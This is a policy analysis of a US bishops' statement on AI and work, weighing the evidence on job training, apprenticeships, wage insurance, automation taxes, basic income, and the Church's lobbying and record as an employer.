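Training works better when it is designed around jobs that employers are trying to fill. In a sectoral program, usually run by a local charity, staff find out which jobs in one industry are hard to fill and pay reasonably well. They screen applicants, teach them the skills for those jobs over several weeks or months, help with problems that might make them drop out, and introduce them to employers.

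Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomized evaluations of such programs, with 6,465 participants. Most participants were Black or Hispanic, and few had a college degree. Earnings rose by 14% to 38% in the year after training. Three of the evaluations followed people for at least five years, and the gains were still 12% to 34% when last measured. The gains came mainly from participants getting better-paid jobs rather than from their being more likely to work.

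Two of the programs have especially long records. Per Scholas began in the Bronx and teaches information technology in 15 weeks, with local employers helping to shape the course. Year Up takes people aged 18 to 24 for six months of classes and a six-month internship, often at a large company. The table compares them with federal training. Its figures come from Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, the same organization's page on Year Up, and, for the cost of federal training, Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*

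| Program | Effect on yearly earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| General federal training | No gain found, but inconclusive | About $2,500 per voucher |
| Per Scholas | About 15% higher in two trials, over 2 and 10 years | About $8,000 |
| Year Up | 30% higher ($8,251) in the seventh year | About $28,290 |

Employers pay 59% of Year Up's cost through fees for interns, which is close to what Leo means when he says individuals shouldn't carry the cost alone. A participant's extra earnings of $8,251 a year would exceed the full cost per participant in about three and a half years.

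These results may not hold if the programs expand greatly. The programs choose applicants who seem motivated, and some require a drug test or a certain level of math and reading. Both Per Scholas trials took place in the Bronx. Success also evidently depends on more than the general method. Per Scholas was one of four providers in a larger trial called WorkAdvance, and the U.S. Department of Labor notes that by the seventh year it was the only one with a statistically significant effect on earnings. Another provider, which trained people for environmental cleanup work in New York, had made little difference even in the second year.

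One of the successful programs, the Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, is directly relevant to Fabre's request for participation because worker representatives have a central role in designing and running it. The partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, runs courses of two to eight weeks when particular employers ask for them. Katz and colleagues report second-year earnings gains of 27% to 35% for this program and the two others in the same evaluation. Since the other two did equally well, this doesn't prove that the worker representatives' role caused the gains, but it does show that a program can share control with unions and still get good results.

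### Whether retraining works for people in AI-exposed jobs

All of these trials enrolled people before ChatGPT came out. More recent evidence comes from *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which used federal training program records to compare people in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who had received only job-search help. In the first version of the study, training raised the pay of people from the more exposed half of occupations by about $1,470 a quarter. People who trained for another AI-intensive job gained about 29% less than those who aimed for more general skills.

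In the revised version, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from highly exposed occupations grew from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of this came from moves into less exposed work, and a smaller part came from courses in skills that complement AI. For someone who has just lost an office job, the common advice to learn AI skills may therefore be worse than advice to move into a different kind of work.

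An extra $12,000 a year is a remarkable gain from a publicly funded course, but the result calls for some caution. Caseworkers chose who got training rather than assigning it at random, and the researchers could match people only on what the records contained. The first version of the study also included only people who had earnings in all three quarters before and after the program, so it left out anyone who finished a course and stayed unemployed.

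Jacobs and Canedy reach a gloomier conclusion from about 23 million records in the same federal system. Only about 5% of participants received any formal training. Among all participants with sufficiently detailed records, 45% returned to their previous industry and 27% to their previous occupation. More than three-quarters of trainees earned more afterward, but many had joined after an unusually bad spell, so their pay might have recovered anyway. Fewer than two in five moved to jobs with less routine mental work.

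The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hyman and colleagues find that training benefits people who use it to change occupations, while Jacobs and Canedy find that the system rarely helps people do so. The federal government spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers for these programs, compared with $25 billion on Pell Grants for college students. Voucher holders choose from more than 75,000 courses without comparable data on how well each one works.

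Employers also retrain people themselves. Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) cites a New York Fed survey which found that many firms adopting AI were teaching their staff to use it rather than laying them off. This helps existing staff but not people the firms haven't hired.

### Apprenticeships and first jobs

An apprentice is paid to work while learning, so apprenticeships suit young people who can't afford to study full-time. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, apprenticeships had the highest success rate of any federally funded training but made up only 2% of it. Employers' choice of apprentices may partly explain the success rate, but apprentices also start with a job, which most trainees lack.

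Employers willing to provide apprenticeships are hard to find. Michelle Sims, who runs a placement firm called YUPRO, told Work Shift that an apprenticeship in mainframe computing costs an employer about $100,000, including wages. She said this is about 25% less than companies usually spend to fill that job, though she sells the service. She also told The Job, a newsletter, that employers don't want to pay because "right now running lean is in." According to the newsletter, the White House was more likely to ask companies for a nonbinding pledge than to offer much new money.

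In four meetings in November 2025, employers gave a similar account to NPower, a charity that trains young adults and veterans for technology jobs. They said they weren't yet replacing junior staff with AI, according to NPower's *Redesigning Early-Career Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026). But they didn't know which jobs would survive, so many preferred contractors and experienced hires, and some wanted two or three years' experience for jobs described as entry-level. Several common beginner's tasks, such as answering help desk requests and testing software, are also among the easiest to automate.

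This uncertainty is the best argument against a large retraining program, because a government that doesn't know which skills will last may pay for the wrong ones. Truck driving was the most common occupation among federal trainees after they finished, at 16%, and self-driving trucks could eventually take much of that work. Year Up's great success came from preparing people for technology and finance, which are now among the most exposed fields. NPower and the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, rated entry-level technology jobs and judged field technicians, equipment installers and cybersecurity analysts to be the least exposed. The first two do physical work in many places, which AI can't yet do well. Cybersecurity analysts work mostly on computers, so their place on the list looks much less safe.

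The employers NPower met wanted critical thinking more than any technical skill. They may be right, but critical thinking is hard to teach in 15 weeks and harder to certify. Short courses tied to actual vacancies are safer. If a 15-week course leads straight to a job that lasts four years, it has paid for itself even if AI then takes over the work. A two-year degree for an occupation that might shrink before graduation is riskier. Congress has moved somewhat in this direction by opening Pell Grants in July 2026 to courses as short as eight weeks, provided at least 70% of students finish and 70% find work.

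### Labor's share of income

Retraining helps people compete for jobs, but it doesn't change who receives the money that AI saves. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

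AI probably explains only a small part of the decline. The share was above 57% in 1970, and most of the drop came before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed earlier automation, foreign competition, weaker unions, and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people.

AI may have recently lowered labor's share of gross income without replacing any workers. Gross income includes the value that equipment loses as it ages, and AI chips lose their value within a few years. When companies spend heavily on data centers, this lost value makes up more of gross income, so labor's share falls even if every worker keeps the same job at the same pay. The figure is good evidence for Fabre's view that power has shifted away from workers, but it is not good evidence that AI caused the shift.

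### Counting the layoffs

Collecting better data on AI layoffs is the most modest of the proposals to protect jobs. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would make large companies and federal agencies report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many jobs they had left unfilled, because of AI. It doesn't appear to have become law by December 2026. Connecticut's new rule covers only layoffs, and the bill's most valuable addition to it is the count of unfilled jobs.

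However, companies may not report accurately. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and none of the employers that filed in the first months answered yes. In public announcements, some companies may instead exaggerate AI's role. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), suggests that some layoffs blamed on AI were due to overhiring in the pandemic or a wish to free up cash for AI investment. It is unclear whether to count layoffs that fund AI investment, such as a new data center, because AI is a reason for the cuts but isn't doing the work of the people who lost their jobs.

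### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paying one. If a billing clerk who earned $45,000 can find only a job at $35,000, the government might pay half the difference, or $5,000 a year, for two years. The payment gives her a reason to accept the job quickly, before a long gap makes her harder to hire.

The federal government used to offer wage insurance to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Jacobs and Canedy cite research showing that it may have increased short-run employment and long-run total earnings. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers when its authorization expired in 2022, and it never covered jobs lost to technology. Economists of different political views have supported a broader version, and President Obama proposed one in 2016. If it covered everyone who lost a long-held job, workers would not have to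 prove that AI was responsible. Such a program would suit older clerks well but would not help young people who have never had a job.

### Taxing automation

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers, along with a 32-hour week and profit sharing. The tax would be hard to apply to software. The insurance company's AI agent replaces workers, but so does a clearer website that leaves customers with fewer questions, and the government would presumably not want to tax the website.

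A better case for changing taxes is that the present system favors machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% and investment in equipment and software at about 5%. With a gap that large, a company can profit from replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. Congress widened the gap in 2025 by permanently allowing companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. Lowering payroll taxes on low-paid work would reduce this bias without requiring a legal definition of a robot, though the government would have to replace the revenue.

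The main objection to taxing or slowing automation is that it could reduce employment as well as growth. According to SIEPR, employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, and the biggest spenders accounted for the increase. In another survey it cites, only 5% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their number of employees, and as many reported gains as losses. If AI helps companies expand, a government that discourages its use may protect the jobs of some call center agents but leave those companies hiring fewer people for other work.

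But companies that are already growing can more easily afford AI, so AI may have little to do with the 10%. One company's growth can also come at its competitors' expense. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots created jobs, while those that did not adopt them lost jobs. A study of adopters alone would have made robots look better for workers than they were.

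Even economists who favor taxing automation tend to want a small tax. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated that the best tax on robots would be between 1% and 3.7% of their value, which would slow adoption only slightly. The objection is also weaker against the kind of plan Leo wants. The insurance company would still automate half its customer service, and the plan would cost it about a quarter of one year's savings. But a company that expected to save much less might drop the project, and a foreign competitor without such obligations would have lower costs.

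### Profit sharing and basic income

If the insurance company gave its workers a fifth of the $8 million it saves each year, the 200 remaining agents would get $8,000 each, and the people who used to do the other 200 jobs would get nothing. Profit sharing can correct an imbalance between a company and its staff, but it rewards those who kept their jobs, and the people Fabre worries about most are often those who lost theirs. To help them, broader ownership, which the popes have favored since 1891, would have to include people outside the company. Alaska does this with its oil money, through a state fund that pays every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

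A basic income would pay everyone all or much of what they need to live on, with no conditions. Andrew Yang centered his 2020 presidential campaign on the idea as a response to automation, and several technology executives have supported it. At $1,000 a month for every American adult, it would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, close to half of what the federal government now spends.

Leo gives a different reason for doubt in no. 149, where he treats aid without work as insufficient. His view is compatible with cash payments, but not with treating them as full compensation for a society without jobs.

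How much this matters depends on whether people who receive money stop working. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues tested this by giving 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and comparing them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment lowered employment by about two percentage points, and recipients worked a little over an hour less a week. Most people therefore kept working much as before, at least when they knew the money would end. The experiment didn't test what they would do with a permanent income, or if jobs were scarce.

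Wage insurance fits no. 149 better, because it pays only people who have found work. For someone who has never had a job, the equivalent would be a subsidy to their first employer. A government could pay part of an apprentice's wages for a year, which would help employers who say they can't afford beginners. Some employers would collect the money for people they were going to hire anyway, so the subsidy would work best if it covered only apprentices beyond a company's usual number.

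## How the statement could influence lawmakers, employers and parishes

Bishops can lobby the people with the power to subsidize apprenticeships or negotiate severance pay for call center agents, which bishops can't do themselves. They can also teach about AI and work in parishes and schools, and set an example with the Church's own payroll and investments. Their words can help allies too. For example, a union organizer at a Catholic hospital can quote an archbishop to its board. Fabre doesn't ask anyone in particular to do any of this, so the effect of his statement depends on who acts on it.

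### Lobbying Congress

Congress already had a more usable list of requests from the bishops than the one in Fabre's statement. On 9 June 2025, the chairmen of six USCCB committees, including Fabre's predecessor Gudziak, wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. They asked for worker protections, job training, public accountability when governments use AI, and human oversight when employers use it to make decisions about workers (USCCB, 2025).

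The requests for accountability and oversight are narrow enough to turn into law. Federal agencies already publish lists of the AI systems they use, so Congress could require them to name an official responsible for each system. It could also require a trained person to review any dismissal that software recommends, although reviewers tend to accept the software's recommendations. The request for job training is as open-ended as Fabre's.

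The chairmen called their recommendations "a modest initial reflection." *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026), an article in the Brooklyn Catholic newspaper The Tablet, treats the letter as the best guide to how the bishops will lobby on AI. It quotes the letter on family life, health care, warfare and energy, but it only mentions labor as a topic and quotes none of the requests about it.

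The bishops' later lobbying has also given work little attention. The conference's Committee on Communications supports a law on AI ethics that would cover, among other things, "the impact of AI on employment," according to the USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence*. But when more than a dozen bishops visited Congress in September 2026, the bill they promoted by name was the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Scanlon (2026), *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*. The Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024 by 91 votes to 3, so the bishops were supporting a cause that was already popular.

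The bishops would have a harder time winning support for protecting workers from AI. President Trump has largely rejected calls to slow AI down, and Scanlon found that some Republicans in Congress were asking companies to regulate themselves, while some Democrats wanted rules. The bishops' appeal also came on a day when lawmakers were preparing to leave Washington until after the November elections. More than a quarter of the members of Congress elected in 2024 were Catholic, but they belong to both parties and have a long history of disagreeing with their bishops.

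Hawley and Warner's bill on reporting AI's effect on jobs would be a good first labor bill for the bishops to support because it has a sponsor from each party. The bishops admit they aren't experts, and they could support the bill without taking a view on what the numbers will show.

The bishops could probably achieve more in state legislatures, which have written most of the rules on hiring software and warehouse quotas. Most states have a Catholic conference that lobbies the legislature. A bishop in Denver who wanted Colorado's law to cover scheduling software could ask legislators to change a specific sentence.

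Other Catholic groups lobby too. In June 2026 the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what the pope's encyclical means for AI policy (Desciak 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). Such letters help most when they ask for the same thing, because five requests for one amendment are harder for a legislator to ignore than five general appeals.

### Pressure from investors

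At the bishops' November 2026 assembly, Fabre presented new guidelines for investing the conference's own money. The bishops approved them by 217 votes to none, with one abstention, according to Christian (2026), in *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto*. The conference follows the guidelines itself and shares them with dioceses and religious orders, which can choose whether to use them.

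Under the new rules, the conference won't invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person," the Associated Press reported. This standard could exclude nearly every large technology company or none of them, depending on who applies it. A company might fail the test for selling software that times workers' toilet breaks, or just for buying training data from badly paid workers in Nairobi.

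Selling a company's shares has little effect on it when other investors readily buy them. Shareholders who keep their shares can question managers and put proposals to a vote, which is probably the better way to help workers. Christian Brothers Investment Services (2026), a Catholic investment firm, advises clients to ask how a company's AI affects workers in hiring, task assignment, monitoring and displacement. Managers can answer with facts, such as how many people they dismissed based on software recommendations.

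Investors have had some success with such questions. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked Apple's shareholders to vote for a report on the company's use of AI. The proposal failed but won 37.5% of the vote, which is a lot for a proposal that management opposed. Catholic investors hold far too few shares to win alone, so they would need the support of pension funds and other large shareholders.

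### Parishes and schools

A priest preaching on Fabre's statement would find that many parishioners know little about the teaching behind it. Of the seven principles of Catholic social teaching, the one on work and workers' rights was the least known, according to a 2022 report from Loyola University New Orleans. Mayer (2026), an essay in the National Catholic Reporter by the head of the Catholic Labor Network, cites the report.

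The USCCB handout *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity* won't help parishes much. It is a page of ten headings with no text under them. The third is "Promote the Dignity of Work," and others concern children, truth, privacy, the environment, transparency and human responsibility for decisions. A parish group that wanted to promote the dignity of work would have to find out for itself what that involves. Even one example under each heading, such as asking a local employer whether software ranks its applicants, would make the page far more useful.

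Bishop Cantú told the November assembly that his AI task force plans to offer training for bishops and work with Catholic universities on AI education, according to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026). The task force also hopes to collect good practices and promote AI literacy, the Associated Press reported, and the bishops are especially worried about how young people use AI.

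Fabre writes about young people who can't find a first job, while the bishops' lobbying and much of their planned teaching concern children who spend too long with chatbots or meet predators online. At the assembly, the bishops discussed young adults mainly as people to evangelize, in a session that Smith (2026) describes in *U.S. bishops address AI, young adults, pro-life priorities and immigration*. These priorities could easily leave out a recent graduate who can't get a job interview.

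Local bishops decide how much of a national message reaches parishioners. The bishops of Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., have issued their own pastoral letter on AI, as reported in Catholic News Agency's *Bishops warn artificial intelligence ‘can never replicate the soul’*. But bishops often say nothing about issues the wider church has raised. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke examined 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for diocesan publications between 2014 and 2019 and found that only 93 mentioned climate change, even though Pope Francis issued his encyclical on the environment during that period. If an encyclical had so little effect on what bishops wrote, a committee chairman's two pages will probably have less, although AI and jobs divide Catholics less along party lines than climate change does.

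### The Church as an employer

The bishops have the most direct power over the people who work for them. Mayer welcomes Fabre's statement but argues that the Church "is not always the exemplary employer" it should be. She wants Catholic institutions to respect workers' rights to earn a living wage, unionize and bargain collectively.

She bases this on *Economic Justice for All*, in which the USCCB applied its principles to the Church itself and wrote that "the Church should be exemplary." The bishops also repeated a warning from a 1971 meeting of the world's bishops that anyone who talks to people about justice "must first be just in their eyes." They named five areas for reform, including wages, employees' rights and investments. They admitted that they couldn't pay church workers properly unless parishioners gave more.

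In their 1986 letter, the bishops wrote, "No one may deny the right to organize without attacking human dignity itself." The letter applies this to church institutions as well. The USCCB's *Labor Day Statement 1987* (1987) repeated the line.

Catholic employers have a mixed record on that promise. In 2009 the USCCB, the Catholic Health Association and several unions agreed on guidelines meant to let hospital workers decide whether to unionize without pressure from either side. Many Catholic hospitals and schools have unions. But in 2023, nurses in two cities went on strike at hospitals run by Ascension, one of the largest Catholic health systems, while trying to win their first contracts.

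Catholic universities differ on whether to bargain with unions. Georgetown bargains with unions of its adjunct professors and graduate assistants. Duquesne fought its adjuncts' union for years, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the National Labor Relations Board had no authority over the dispute because Duquesne is religious. In 2025 Loyola Marymount in Los Angeles used the same exemption to stop recognizing a faculty union. The Supreme Court had already put teachers at church-run schools outside federal labor law in 1979. At many Catholic institutions, then, workers have a union only if the employer agrees to one, which makes the bishops' teaching their main protection.

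Unemployment insurance law raises a similar problem for workers who lose their jobs. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Wisconsin had violated the Constitution by refusing a Catholic charity the religious exemption from the state's unemployment tax. The charity wanted to use a program run by the Wisconsin bishops, which it said provided equivalent benefits at lower cost. If so, its workers lose nothing, but bishops who ask companies to look after displaced workers should be ready to show that the Church's program pays as well as the state's.

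Private schools, many of them Catholic, paid teachers an average base salary of about $46,400 in the 2020–21 school year, compared with $61,600 at public schools, according to the US Department of Education. Pay is lower partly because schools reduce tuition for poor families, and some teachers accept less because they believe in the work. The low pay still makes it awkward for the Church to urge other employers to pay family wages.

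AI will soon pose challenges for Catholic employers too, if it hasn't already. Catholic Charities USA's *An Exciting and Fearsome Tool* (2026), a guide to help leaders of local agencies judge particular AI products before adopting them, lists human resources, client intake and case management among the areas where AI could help. An agency that used AI to rank applicants for a caseworker's job would face the same questions about notice, errors and appeals as any company.

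Catholic hospitals matter even more because they treat more than one in seven American patients each day, according to Catholic Health Association figures cited by the Associated Press. They need aides, cleaners, cooks and billing clerks as well as doctors. If these hospitals agreed to tell staff how software sets their shifts, they would protect many of the low-wage workers Fabre has in mind without waiting for Congress. He couldn't order this, since hospitals usually answer to their own boards and to the religious orders that sponsor them.

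As a committee chairman, Fabre can only urge others to act, but as archbishop of Louisville he can set rules for his own offices. He could promise that no one will lose a job there solely because software recommended it, and that the archdiocese will tell job applicants whenever software ranks them. This would cost very little, and other bishops could copy it.

### How people received the statement

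Catholic news outlets mostly reported the statement without challenging it. The Catholic Herald's *USCCB urges Catholics to be ‘builders of communion’ in age of AI* summarizes it at length and quotes no critics or outside experts. Catholic Culture's *US bishops’ Labor Day statement highlights challenges of AI* is a short news item. The Associated Press covered the bishops' work on AI for a general audience in November, reporting on the task force and the investment rules but not mentioning the Labor Day statement.

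Mayer's essay is the most interesting response because she runs the Catholic Labor Network, which could use the text. The network is setting up local chapters, and its members can use the statement in a dispute at a particular hospital or school. But she says both young and low-wage workers are "disproportionately affected by the growth of AI," as well as by unstable jobs and stagnant wages. Fabre made that claim about AI only for the young. The rest of her case is good, but an employer who knows the evidence could use this error to dismiss it.

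### Whether the bishops should write about this at all

Bishops acknowledge that they have no training in labor economics or computer science. The six chairmen told Congress in 2025, "We are not technical experts, but pastors." In a video for the conference, Cantú said that bishops "don't know much" about technology but are learning quickly.

The bishops have a good defense against the charge that they are meddling. Whether constant surveillance degrades a worker is a moral question, and engineers have no special authority on it, just as economists aren't the only people who may have opinions about poverty. Pastors also meet people who have lost jobs, and may hear about problems that payroll records don't show.

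But the defense works better for moral claims than for factual ones, and Fabre makes both. Being a pastor doesn't support his claim that young people have been hit hardest so far, which depends on the Stanford study being right.

A lack of technical knowledge doesn't excuse the statement's vagueness either. Fabre doesn't need to understand language models to say that workers should see their quotas in writing, or that a retraining program should report how many people found jobs. The bishops of 1986 weren't economists, but they consulted economists and made specific proposals. A general statement has the advantage that Catholics of both parties can accept it, but their agreement isn't worth much if they can accept it without changing anything.

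### What earlier statements achieved

The clearest sign that bishops can change opinion comes from *The Challenge of Peace*, a 1983 letter on nuclear weapons that criticized the arms race. The bishops issued it after long public debate. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, found that the share of Catholics who thought the country spent too much on arms rose from 32% to 54% within a year, while Protestant opinion hardly moved. Much of the change faded soon afterward. News that everyone saw is unlikely to explain the rise, since it should have moved Protestants too, but surveys of this kind include only a few hundred Catholics.

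A more ordinary document can go almost unnoticed. In a 2011 survey by a research center at Georgetown, only 16% of Catholic adults had heard of the bishops' 2007 voting guide, and about three-quarters of those who had heard of it said it had not influenced their 2008 vote. The bishops had approved that guide as a body and promoted it in parishes. They have so far done neither with Fabre's statement.

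*Economic Justice for All* had a much bigger campaign behind it. The bishops held hearings, published drafts from 1984 on and argued in public with business leaders. Simon and Novak's lay commission published a rival report before the first draft appeared. So the campaign got prominent Catholics to argue about poverty and work.

Its effect on policy is harder to find. The bishops wanted families below the poverty line to pay no income tax, and the Tax Reform Act of 1986 exempted most of them. But President Reagan signed that law three weeks before the bishops approved their final text, and he and members of both parties had their own reasons for supporting it. The bishops also asked for a higher minimum wage, which had been $3.35 since 1981. Congress raised it in two steps to $4.25 by 1991, still short of the roughly $5 needed to make up for inflation. Unions had also pushed for the increase.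 Union membership, which the bishops defended, fell from 17.5% of workers in 1986 to about 10% today.

This record is modest, but the 1986 requests were specific enough to check. It will be hard to tell whether Congress did what Fabre asked, because almost any law on AI or training would fit his request.

The bishops' greatest success came from the 1919 Program of Social Reconstruction, a more detailed document with less formal backing. The priest and economist John Ryan drafted it, and four bishops issued it. Stewart recalls in *Labor Day in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Washington's Catholic newspaper, that it called for minimum-wage laws, unemployment protection, social insurance and a right to organize. Many of these became law in the New Deal more than a decade later. Ryan served on the council that advised President Roosevelt on the Social Security Act of 1935.

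Stewart notes that the bishops didn't write the act. The Depression did far more than any church document to persuade Congress. But when politicians looked for ideas, Ryan had spent more than 25 years working out how a minimum wage and unemployment insurance should work, and he was available to explain them. Cantú's task force has promised to keep monitoring AI's effects on labor and advocating for workers. One of its three academic consultants, the bioethicist Charles Camosy, told the Associated Press that he mostly brings concerns about health care. To repeat Ryan's success, the task force would need someone who knows as much about employment law as he knew about wages and is willing to work on it for years.
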